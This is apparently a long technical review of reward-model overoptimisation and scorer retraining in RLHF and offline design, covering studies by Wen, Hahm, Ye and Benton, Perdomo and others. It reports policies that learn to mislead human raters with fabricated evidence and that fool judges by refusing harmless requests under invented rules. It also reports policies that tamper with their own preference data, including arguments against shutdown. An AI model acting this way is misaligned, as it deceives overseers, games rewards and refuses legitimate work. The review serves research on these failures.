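Wen and colleagues' main experiment tested whether optimisation makes outputs harder for people to judge. Their models wrote programs, and also answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for their answers. For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. Raters then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer to a question.

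| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they were not being lazy. But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. On the story questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Models trained on true correctness misled raters far less often.

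*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later post on the ICLR Blogposts site, casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the policy saw only shortened versions, which lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Training could therefore reward answers for sounding right but do little to reward correct ones.

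Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they removed the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two cases, but they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They do not dispute the general risk. Wen and colleagues' figures are still evidence that trained outputs can mislead raters, but they do not reliably show how often well-designed training produces such outputs.

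### Stronger judges misled

Models can mislead stronger models too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* follows Gao and colleagues' design, with a 120-billion-parameter language model as the gold judge and smaller language models as the scorers. When the scorers did not reason before scoring, the gold judge's scores for the policies eventually fell, as in the original experiment. When the scorers had also learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning, those scores kept rising.

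The rise did not reflect better answers. One policy with eight billion parameters had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. The gold judge rated these refusals highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. In a retraining loop, either judge would have labelled many of these refusals as good and so strengthened the scorer's error.

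Ordinary tests gave little warning that policies would fool the gold judge. Two small judges, each with four billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a held-out set, but only training against the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that fooled the gold judge. A judge that copies another more closely can also copy its weaknesses, which the optimiser can then exploit.

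Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that the first judge error an optimiser finds depends on how often the starting policy produces a type of bad response, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A type that appears in 1% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded six times per 1,000 responses, while one that appears in 0.1% and is always accepted is rewarded only once. The product correctly identified the first error exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six.

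The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. In one comparison, the policy exploited a judge with 98% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93% accuracy in only one run. Lyu and colleagues also simulated a repair by blocking one type of bad response in four runs, and each time the policy went on to exploit another type. However, they had deliberately trained the starting policies to produce the bad responses. Without that training, such responses were extremely rare and no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps.

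### Alignment tampering

Retraining can also teach a scorer the wrong preferences when the judge makes no mistake. A comparison records which response is better but not why, and the policy being trained usually writes both responses. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how these two facts can let a policy pass a bias on to the scorer. The paper uses the term for cases where a model influences the preference data collected for its own training so that the training reinforces unwanted behaviour.

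The researchers built the necessary correlation between bias and quality into the policy themselves. They had GPT-4.1-mini write accurate, safe responses that repeatedly mentioned the word "AI", and harmful, unhelpful responses that did not mention it. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to produce both types when a prompt contained "can you", so its biased answers were better than its unbiased ones from the start. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether ordinary training ever creates such a strong correlation.

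The policy wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair. In 41.21% of pairs only the preferred response contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. For twenty human raters judging responses to 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs with similar content, it preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its choices scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

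Optimisation then amplified the bias. The share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 0.194 to 1.0 both under reinforcement learning and when the researchers trained the policy directly on the comparisons. With best-of-16 sampling, it rose from 0.20 to 0.60. The answers also improved, so someone who monitored only their quality would have thought the training successful. Best-of-$n$ sampling amplified nine other biases too, including promotion of Nike, claims that women are superior to men and arguments against shutting the model down.

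Replacing the reward model with an independent one did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four, and all of them usually preferred the version without the word when the content was otherwise similar. The bias still grew as best-of-$n$ sampling considered more responses, because this policy's biased responses were better. The scorers were not at fault, since the policy produced few good responses without the bias.

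Two other experiments separate the causes. In the first, best-of-16 sampling still raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2% when the biased responses were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two types were about equally good. In the second, the researchers used the tampered comparisons to train reward models for two ordinary policies, and the bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The tampered comparisons can therefore increase bias in a policy even when the bias is unrelated to the quality of that policy's responses.

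Hahm and colleagues also ran five rounds of retraining. After each round, the best policy so far answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the responses. The researchers then trained a new reward model on all the preference pairs collected so far and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial policy. In rounds 2 and 3, the bias grew much as it had in round 1. It grew more slowly in round 4 and far more slowly in round 5, but answer quality also improved more slowly in round 5.

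| Share of all pairs collected so far | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred response is biased | 41.21% | 28.52% | 22.48% | 18.32% | 16.88% |
| Both responses are biased | 3.12% | 34.38% | 49.69% | 59.41% | 64.52% |
| Only the rejected response is biased | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The percentages in the top row fall because the dataset is growing. The number of pairs in which only the preferred response was biased rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590, while the number in which only the rejected response was biased stayed at about six. The loop diluted the evidence for the bias but added almost none against it, because a policy that nearly always mentions AI writes hardly any good answers that don't mention it. Hahm and colleagues attribute the improvement in the last rounds to this dilution. That may not be the whole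 explanation, because in another of their tests, mixing just 5% of pairs favouring the bias into an ordinary preference dataset amplified the bias under best-of-$n$ sampling.

Three reward models designed to resist exploitation did no better at separating bias from quality. During reinforcement learning, two of them kept the bias rate below 0.7 but also limited how much the answers improved. With the third, the rate reached 1.0. The researchers' own detection method looks for prompts whose responses fall into two distinct groups with different scores. It responded to the tampering, but more than half of the prompts it flagged did not contain the trigger phrase.

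### Written feedback from a stronger expert

A judge who explains a verdict gives more information than one who only compares outputs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how far such explanations could reduce the number of expert judgements needed. A stronger model played the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for alignment research experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. The scorer in the retraining loop was based on the weaker model in each case.

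They measured each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. The gap is how much training directly on the expert's scores improves those scores. That training took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. The table gives the share each method recovered and how many times fewer assessments it needed than direct training.

| How the scorer learned from the expert | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
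|---|---|---|
| No learning from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance or examples in its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the scorer's prompt used the fewest assessments, about 3,000 for the stories, but helped little more after the first update. For the research plans, it did no better than a scorer that had learned nothing from the expert. Fine-tuning the scorer itself worked much better. For the stories, the fine-tuned version that used the fewest assessments needed 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more in each round, while the version that recovered the whole gap used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more in each round.

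The expert's written comments made a large difference. Ye and Benton trained another scorer on the expert's numerical scores alone, using as many assessments as any version had used for the stories. Each update made it agree with the expert again, but within 200 training steps the policy was again overoptimising against it. A scorer trained on the comments without the numbers did as well as one trained on both. Written comments might also help with alignment tampering, since a judge could praise an answer's accuracy and criticise its irrelevant mentions of AI, but neither team tested this.

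Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Like Asghari and colleagues' judge, the expert was a language model that also graded the final results. The expert was also vulnerable to optimisation. When the researchers trained the policies directly on its scores for long enough, the outputs lost their variety, and the researchers had to stop the runs early by hand.

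## Retraining without new judgements

Ye and Benton's loop needed thousands of expert assessments, and sometimes nobody can supply any. A test may be too dangerous or expensive to run, or no judge may be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Even without labels, the optimiser's outputs show where the search is going. To retrain on them, developers must replace the missing judgement with an assumption. They have assumed that the old labels already cover the outputs, that the scoring function overrates the outputs, or that the outputs are better than earlier ones.

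### Reweighting the old examples

Importance weighting keeps the old labels and changes how much each one counts. As before, let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the distribution of the optimiser's outputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}(x)] = \mathbb{E}_p\big[w(x)\,\text{loss}(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

An old example that the optimiser now produces ten times as often gets a weight of 10. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the same scorer as labelling the optimiser's outputs and training on them.

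Reweighting the existing judgements mainly helps a scorer that lacks the capacity to represent true quality exactly, because such a scorer must make errors on some inputs and the weights determine which ones. If a scorer can represent true quality exactly, the same function minimises the loss under any weights, so the weights make no difference when there is plenty of data.

Suppose that true quality is again $4x - x^2$, that the designers have exact measurements at $x = 0$, 1, 2 and 3, and that their scorer is a straight line. The best-fitting line is $1 + x$, which sends the optimiser to the right even though quality falls beyond $x = 2$. If the designs at 2 and 3 count a hundred times as much as the others, the slope becomes about −0.7 and the optimiser turns back. But if the optimiser has already gone to $x = 5$, every measured design has a weight of zero, so the weighted loss is zero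 whatever the scorer predicts and can't guide retraining.

Weighting also works badly when old examples exist but are rare. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning raised a blind spot's share of the output from 0.1% to 83%, so responses inside it get a weight of 830 and the rest get 0.17. Among 10,000 old labelled responses, about ten come from the blind spot, and they carry 83% of the weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 15, so the 10,000 labels are about as informative as 15 labels on new outputs. The problem is worse with comparisons, because a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. Pairs with both responses from the blind spot should supply 69% of the weighted loss, but there is only a 1% chance that 10,000 old pairs include even one.

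In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) applied the method to language models, where both probabilities in the ratio can be computed exactly. They prove that the weighted scorer approaches the best available one for the current policy as the data grow. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that weight. They note that a language model gives every possible response some probability, so the ratio is always finite. This satisfies the theorem, but a finite dataset can still lack examples of some kinds of response.

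The procedure trains the policy on 100,000 samples, reweights the original comparisons, retrains the reward model on them and then resumes training the policy. It also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. A larger reward model acted as the gold scorer, labelling the data and judging the results. On summarisation, a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with this procedure, averaged over three runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

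It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues capped each ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. This limited each pair's weight to at most 0.23% above its ordinary value, and even a pair that had become $10^{43}$ times less probable would keep about 90% of its ordinary weight. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave a win rate of 67.5%. Some of the remaining gain may come from switching to a newly trained reward model, which is likely to have somewhat different blind spots. The clearest evidence for weighting is a small demonstration with two-dimensional inputs, a tiny scorer and unaltered weights. The method came close to the best possible result in three rounds,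 while ordinary training stopped improving.

Fannjiang and Listgarten proposed the same correction for design problems in 2020 and called it autofocusing. It works with an optimiser called CbAS, which trains a generative model of designs and gradually shifts it towards those the surrogate rates highly. After each shift, autofocusing refits the surrogate with weights $p_t(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0$ is the generative model fitted to the original data and $p_t$ is the current one. These densities are only estimates of how the data were distributed, unlike a language model's probabilities for its own samples. In Trabucco and colleagues' Design-Bench tests, the average result was lower with autofocusing than without it on six of eight problems, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

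### Assuming that the outputs are overrated

If there are no old examples where the optimiser goes, developers can assume that high scores there are mistakes. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build this assumption into the training of a surrogate:

1. Take designs from the training data and improve each one by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate.
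2. Update the surrogate to fit the measured values, while lowering its scores for the new designs and raising its scores for the training designs.
3. Repeat with the updated surrogate until training ends.
4. Start from the best measured designs and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished surrogate.

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of designs that the ascent reaches. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[(R(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[R(x)]\big),$$

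where $y$ is the measured value and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure is a retraining loop with an assumption in place of the judge.

A surrogate that stored a separate score for every design shows what the penalty does. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$R(x) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right).$$

The correction uses the same kind of ratio as importance weighting, but applies it directly to the score. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a design that the ascent reaches ten times as often as it occurs in the data loses 4.5 points, while one that the ascent never reaches gains 0.5. Under the formula alone, the score of a design absent from the data can fall indefinitely. In a neural network, nearby measured designs limit the fall because their scores depend on the same parameters.

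No measurement determines the right size for the penalty. The researchers adjust $\alpha$ automatically so that the designs found by the ascent score on average no more than a fixed amount above the training designs. They set this amount to half a standard deviation of the measured values for designs described by continuous numbers, and to two standard deviations for sequences. They also prove that, if $\alpha$ is large enough and both the surrogate and true quality change smoothly, the average score of the designs found by the ascent is no higher than their average true quality. A surrogate that gave every design the same very low score would also satisfy this guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the surrogate ranks new designs correctly.

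The experiments are therefore more informative. In the Design-Bench tests, each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true quality of the best one, averaged over eight runs.

| Problem | Best design in the training data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| DNA sequence, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
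| Drug molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| Neural network layout | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconducting material | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| Four-legged robot, walking to a target | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

The conservative model did better on six of the eight problems. The running robot shows the benefit most clearly, since plain gradient ascent produced robots much slower than the best one already known. For the superconductors, the penalty seems to have prevented real improvements. (The true quality there came from a model built by experts, not from a laboratory.)

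Choosing the best of 128 designs requires testing all 128, so the benchmark allows new judgements at the end. In the original experiments, the median design from the conservative model was worse than the best training design on the superconductor, running robot and hopping robot tasks. On the hopping robot task, the median design scored 0.375 and the best training design scored 1.0. Someone who could build only one design would often have done better by keeping the best existing one.

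The conservative model was also less sensitive to the number of ascent steps. With an ordinary surrogate, true quality rose at first and then fell as the optimiser took more steps.

Newer methods have overtaken the conservative model. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 25 methods on five of these problems. The conservative model had an average rank of 10.3, plain gradient ascent 12.0, and the best method 3.1. These averages hide how much the conservative model's benefit varied by problem. It was again far ahead of plain gradient ascent on the running robot and behind it on the superconductor.

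### From fooling images to adversarial reward models

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had tried a related idea with image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). They evolved images that looked like noise or abstract patterns to people but that a classifier confidently identified as familiar objects. They then gave these images their own class, retrained the classifier and evolved new images against it. The assumption was safe in this case because people could see that the images did not show the objects.

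Retraining helped more with photographs than with handwritten digits. For photographs, the typical confidence the search could achieve fell from 88% to 12%. For digits, even after fifteen rounds of retraining, the search still found meaningless images that the classifier accepted with 99.99% confidence. The researchers suspected that their evolved patterns were easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. Correct labels were evidently not enough, because what the classifier learned from them also had to carry over to the images the next search would find.

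Bukharin and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find responses that the target reward model scored highly but that were suspect because reward models disagreed about them. They added these responses to the training data as the rejected option in comparisons with ordinary responses. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit, and policies trained with them were more stable.

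Choosing responses on which the reward models disagree makes training less likely to penalise good ones, but it misses any blind spot that the models share.

Comparisons also limit how far the assumption can push a score down. A conservative model's penalty stays equally strong however low the score gets, but the push from a comparison weakens once the reward model ranks the two responses as the label does. A mistaken label can still lower a good response's score, because the push is nearly at full strength when that response starts well above the other one.

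### Assuming that the outputs are better

Another way to retrain the reward model without new judgements is to assume that training has improved the policy, as it is meant to. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) have the policy answer each prompt before and after an update, label the later answer as better, and train the reward model on these pairs.

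The method uses the old reward model to filter the labels. Let $\Delta$ be that model's score for the later answer minus its score for the earlier one, and let $\epsilon$ be the standard deviation of its scores for the earlier answers. The method drops a pair if $\Delta$ is below $-\epsilon$ and keeps all the others. It therefore keeps pairs where the old reward model scores the earlier answer slightly higher, even though the label favours the later one. These pairs can correct the old reward model, whereas those with a large positive $\Delta$ mostly repeat what it already predicts.

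The researchers started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a reward model of the same size. They used a third of their 60,000 prompts to update the policy, a third to retrain the reward model and a third to update the policy again. The retraining data also included comparisons labelled by the original reward model, to preserve what that model had learned. GPT-4 judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that adjusts for the length of answers. The policy's win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Training with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used all the prompts for the policy.

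The reward model also improved, with its average accuracy on RewardBench rising from 84.7% to 87.0%. The whole increase came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points, while the other three categories showed no net change. The researchers attribute this to the policy's strength in reasoning, which made its later answers in that category more reliably better than its earlier ones. The new reward model also helped a policy that had not supplied the pairs. Mistral 7B's win rate was 46.8% after training with the new reward model, compared with 42.0% after training with the original.

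The benefit may have come largely from training on the later answers, rather than from assuming they were better. In one variant, the old reward model chose the winner between the earlier and later answers instead. The policy's win rate fell by less than a point, and the retrained reward model's accuracy was slightly higher.

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that the policy and reward model keep improving, but it assumes that the labels are right on average, which is the point in question. In one test, they split 40,000 prompts across four rounds of training. The policy's win rate rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, before falling to 40.3%. In the last round, the reward model still preferred the updated policy's answer 57.7% of the time. Their safeguard stops the process when this figure is below 60%, so it would have caught the decline. But the figure comes from the reward model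 that the policy is optimising against, and a more serious blind spot in that model could have kept it high.

### When each assumption is false

A high score after optimisation is evidence of error under one assumption and of progress under the other. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how far the optimisation has gone. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, where one response in 1,000 was in the blind spot, average quality rose until $\lambda$ reached about 0.5 and then collapsed. In the figures below, the two halves of that run are separate updates and each tie counts as half.

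| Update | Chance that a later response is better than an earlier one | Share of later responses that are overrated |
|---|---|---|
| From $\lambda = 0$ to 0.5 | 60% | 7% |
| From $\lambda = 0.5$ to 1 | 19% | 83% |

After the first update, the assumption that new outputs are better is right more often than not, and penalising every output would mostly lower scores that were correct. After the second, that assumption is wrong more often than not, and the penalty would mostly lower scores that were incorrect. The veto in Mutual-Taught would not help, because the old scorer gives the bad responses 9 points, more than almost any ordinary response gets, so the veto would keep exactly the pairs that are wrong.

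The same thing can happen in a design problem. In the worked example with a quadratic scorer, the first search stopped at a design that the scorer rated at about twice its true quality, so lowering that score would have been right. After one new measurement, the next search stopped almost exactly at the best design, and lowering the score there would have moved the optimiser away from it.

A third assumption, used in majority-vote training, is that the most common answer is the best. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that generates ten replies to each prompt, groups those that imply one another, and treats a reply from the largest group as preferred if that group has at least four members. In their reimplementation, the method won 57.1% of summarisation comparisons, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, and its results varied widely between runs.

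### What a fixed dataset can support

No retraining method can recover information that is missing from both the data and the method's assumptions. Qian and colleagues review proofs by Balkanski and Singer, some with other co-authors, that the necessary information can be missing even in problems that look easy. One proof concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimise when anyone can evaluate them. It constructs a class of such functions, with values between 0 and 1, that a program can learn to predict accurately on average from a moderate number of samples. Yet no method can guarantee to find a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum from the same kind of data, whatever distribution the samples come from. Where the minimum lies depends on a hidden grouping of the variables. The values of almost all inputs are easy to predict without knowing the crucial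 part of that grouping, so the samples practically never reveal it.

Qian and colleagues prove that it is enough for a scorer to be accurate wherever the optimiser consults it. One of their results covers the greedy method of choosing a fixed number of items, which repeatedly adds the item that raises the score most. The result applies to problems where each item adds no more value to a larger collection than to a smaller one. With ten items to choose and a perfect scorer, the method is guaranteed to achieve at least 65% of the best possible value. If every score along its path is within 5% of the truth, the guarantee falls to 42%, because small errors can affect each of the ten choices.

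For gradient descent on a convex function, what matters is the accuracy of the slopes. Suppose that the true slope is never steeper than $G$, that no two points in the search region are more than $D$ apart, and that the learned slope is within $\zeta$ of the true one at every point the method visits. After $T$ steps, the average of the visited points is at most

$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt{T}} + \zeta D$$

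above the minimum. More steps shrink the first term, but $\zeta D$ remains however long the search continues.

But retraining the scorer changes the path, and nobody can check the scorer's accuracy along the new path without new judgements. Qian and colleagues' own method, which had an average rank of 3.1, is meant to anticipate the path. It arranges old designs into sequences that move gradually towards higher measured quality, trains a generative model on them, and has the model continue them. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems motivate this method but do not guarantee that it works.

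A fixed dataset can still lead to designs better than any it contains. Trabucco and colleagues give the example of a quality that is the sum of separate contributions from different parts of a design. If one tested robot has excellent front legs and another has excellent hind legs, a surrogate that learns the two contributions can give a higher score to a robot with both. This works as long as the parts contribute separately. If the front legs only work well with a particular kind of hind leg, the combination may fail, and the old data may contain no sign of the problem.

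This is why offline methods tend to avoid designs whose surrogate scores are uncertain, whereas a loop with a judge can deliberately test them. In their review of offline design, Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using the available measurements to test designs that are both promising and uncertain, then making the final choice with an offline method.

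## When the loop repeats: convergence, cycling and self-reinforcing errors

With a judge available, developers can repeat the retraining loop for as many rounds as their budget allows. The scorer determines what the policy produces, and those outputs become the training data for the next scorer, so a fault in one round can affect all the later ones.

The loop can settle at a good point, settle at a bad one, or cycle, with the optimiser moving back and forth between regions where the scorer is wrong. All three can happen in the design problem with a single adjustable number, where true quality was $4x - x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 5. The quadratic scorer settled almost exactly at the best design, $x = 2$, while the straight-line scorer, which kept all its labels, settled at 0.

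With the straight line, the loop cycles if the designers throw away old tests. Suppose that each round they test many designs, spread evenly over the half-unit at whichever end of the range the current line scores higher, and fit the next line to those tests alone. Between 4.5 and 5, quality falls as $x$ rises, so the fitted line has a slope of −5.5 and sends the optimiser to the other end. Between 0 and 0.5 the fitted slope is 3.5, which sends it back. The cycle never ends, even though every label is correct and each line is accurate to within 0.05 points on the designs it was fitted to. If the designers instead kept the tests from every round, the line would have to pass near both groups and would slope downwards. This would nearly stop the cycling, but the optimiser would stay at the low end, where quality is poor, for almost 280 rounds before the tests there outweighed those at the high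 end.

### Stable points and best points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed loops like this in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $D(\phi)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\phi$. In the retraining loop, the model is the scorer, and $D(\phi)$ describes the outputs of an optimiser working against it, with the judge's labels. Retraining on the newest data alone means

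$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi_t)}\big[\text{loss}(z;\phi)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of any model when each is tested on the data it would bring about.

Retraining can settle on a model that does not have the lowest error, as an example with a biased coin shows. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + 0.2X + 0.2\theta X$, so it depends partly on the prediction. Starting from $\theta = 0$, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching a stable point at 0.25. The average squared error there is 0.1875. At $\theta = 1/3$ it would be 0.1833, because more extreme predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict. But retraining would not stay at 1/3,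 since the best fit to the resulting data is 0.27.

Both definitions concern the accuracy of a scorer's predictions, but a scorer also needs to lead to good outputs. A straight line that slopes downwards from the correct value at $x = 0$ has no error on the one design it selects, so it is both stable and optimal even though that design is poor.

Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence involves three numbers. The sensitivity $s$ limits how far the data can move, on average, when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ is the minimum amount by which the loss curves upwards, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. If

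$$\frac{sL}{\gamma} < 1,$$

retraining converges to a single stable point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most this ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The stable and optimal points are also close together when $s$ is small. If the ratio is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, there are cases where retraining never settles.

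A strong optimiser can easily violate the condition. If it always picks the design with the highest score, changing the line's slope from 0.01 to −0.01 moves its output from 5 to 0. A KL penalty makes the outputs change more gradually with the scores, so it should also help a loop converge.

### Keeping the whole history

In the simplest cycle in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, the learner predicts a number that turns out to be 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and every one is wrong. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider retraining on every past outcome instead. Each prediction is then the average of the outcomes so far, which tends towards ½, the best possible prediction in this problem. The squared error falls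 from 1 to about 0.25.

Their general theorem uses the no-regret idea that also underlies DAgger. Suppose a no-regret method produces a series of models, and each prediction is made by one of them picked at random. On the data that result from using this mixture, no single model would do better than the mixture by more than the method's average regret, which shrinks to zero. The theorem holds however the data respond to the model. But the guarantee again concerns accuracy, and a mixture can be nearly stable while most of the designs are poor. This can happen in the straight-line example with all tests kept, where the loop spends about 280 rounds at one end before first visiting the other.

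The mixture is necessary because a single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once $sL/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. Keeping only a little history extends the safe range slightly. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure of sensitivity, for which retraining on the newest data can fail above a ratio of 1. Averaging the last two rounds' data raises that limit to about 1.155.

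### A policy that anticipates retraining

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, ask what a policy would do if its training accounted for the next scorer. They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, leads by producing outputs. The scorer follows by taking the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that best fit the judge's labels on those outputs. The policy's objective $J$ is its average score under this scorer, minus the KL penalty.

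A small change to the policy affects this objective in two ways. It changes the outputs, which earn different scores from the current scorer. It also changes the next scorer's training data, and hence the scores that the next scorer will give. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{effect on the next scorer}}.$$

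Ordinary training uses only the first term, because reinforcement learning treats the scorer as fixed while it improves the policy. The second term is also hard to compute, because the exact formula requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the scorer, and knowing the judge's verdict on outputs it hasn't seen.

For a scorer trained on numerical labels with squared error, Gauthier and colleagues replace the second term with a simpler correction to each output's score, proportional to

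$$-\big(R(x)-U(x)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi R(x)\rVert^2.$$

The correction lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones. It is larger for outputs whose scores would change more if the scorer trained on them.

Anticipating the next scorer can favour good outputs even though the objective is still a learned score, as the straight-line example shows. A least-squares fit with an adjustable constant has errors that average zero over its training data. If the scorer trains only on the policy's latest outputs and the labels are correct, the average score after retraining equals the outputs' average true quality. An optimiser that took this into account would choose $x = 2$, even though no straight line peaks there. If the judge is wrong, the average score equals the average quality the judge reports, and anticipating retraining would favour outputs that mislead the judge.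 This exact equality doesn't hold for a scorer trained on comparisons, because they determine only differences between scores.

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of ordinary training. By their account, the policy exploits the scorer's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the errors the policy exploits.

### Whether retraining reinforces the errors

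In their simplest experiment, each output is a list of 50 numbers. True quality peaks at 10 when the first three numbers are 2 and the other 47 are zero. The scorer is a weighted sum of the numbers, so it can't represent a peak. It starts with weights of about 1 on the first three numbers and small random weights on the rest. In each of 300 rounds, the policy takes one small step towards a higher score, and the scorer then takes one step towards the true quality of that single output. Under ordinary training, the policy moves the other 47 numbers further and further from zero, and true quality falls. With the correction, the policy ends close to the peak, but this version of the correction uses the true quality of each output.

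Gauthier and colleagues also prove where the ordinary loop ends up in an idealised version in which the policy moves straight to its best output in each round. All the outputs lie along the direction of the scorer's starting weights, and the loop settles beyond the best point in that direction. With the experiment's settings and typical starting weights, the final output has a quality of about 3.9, compared with 6.0 for the best output in that direction.

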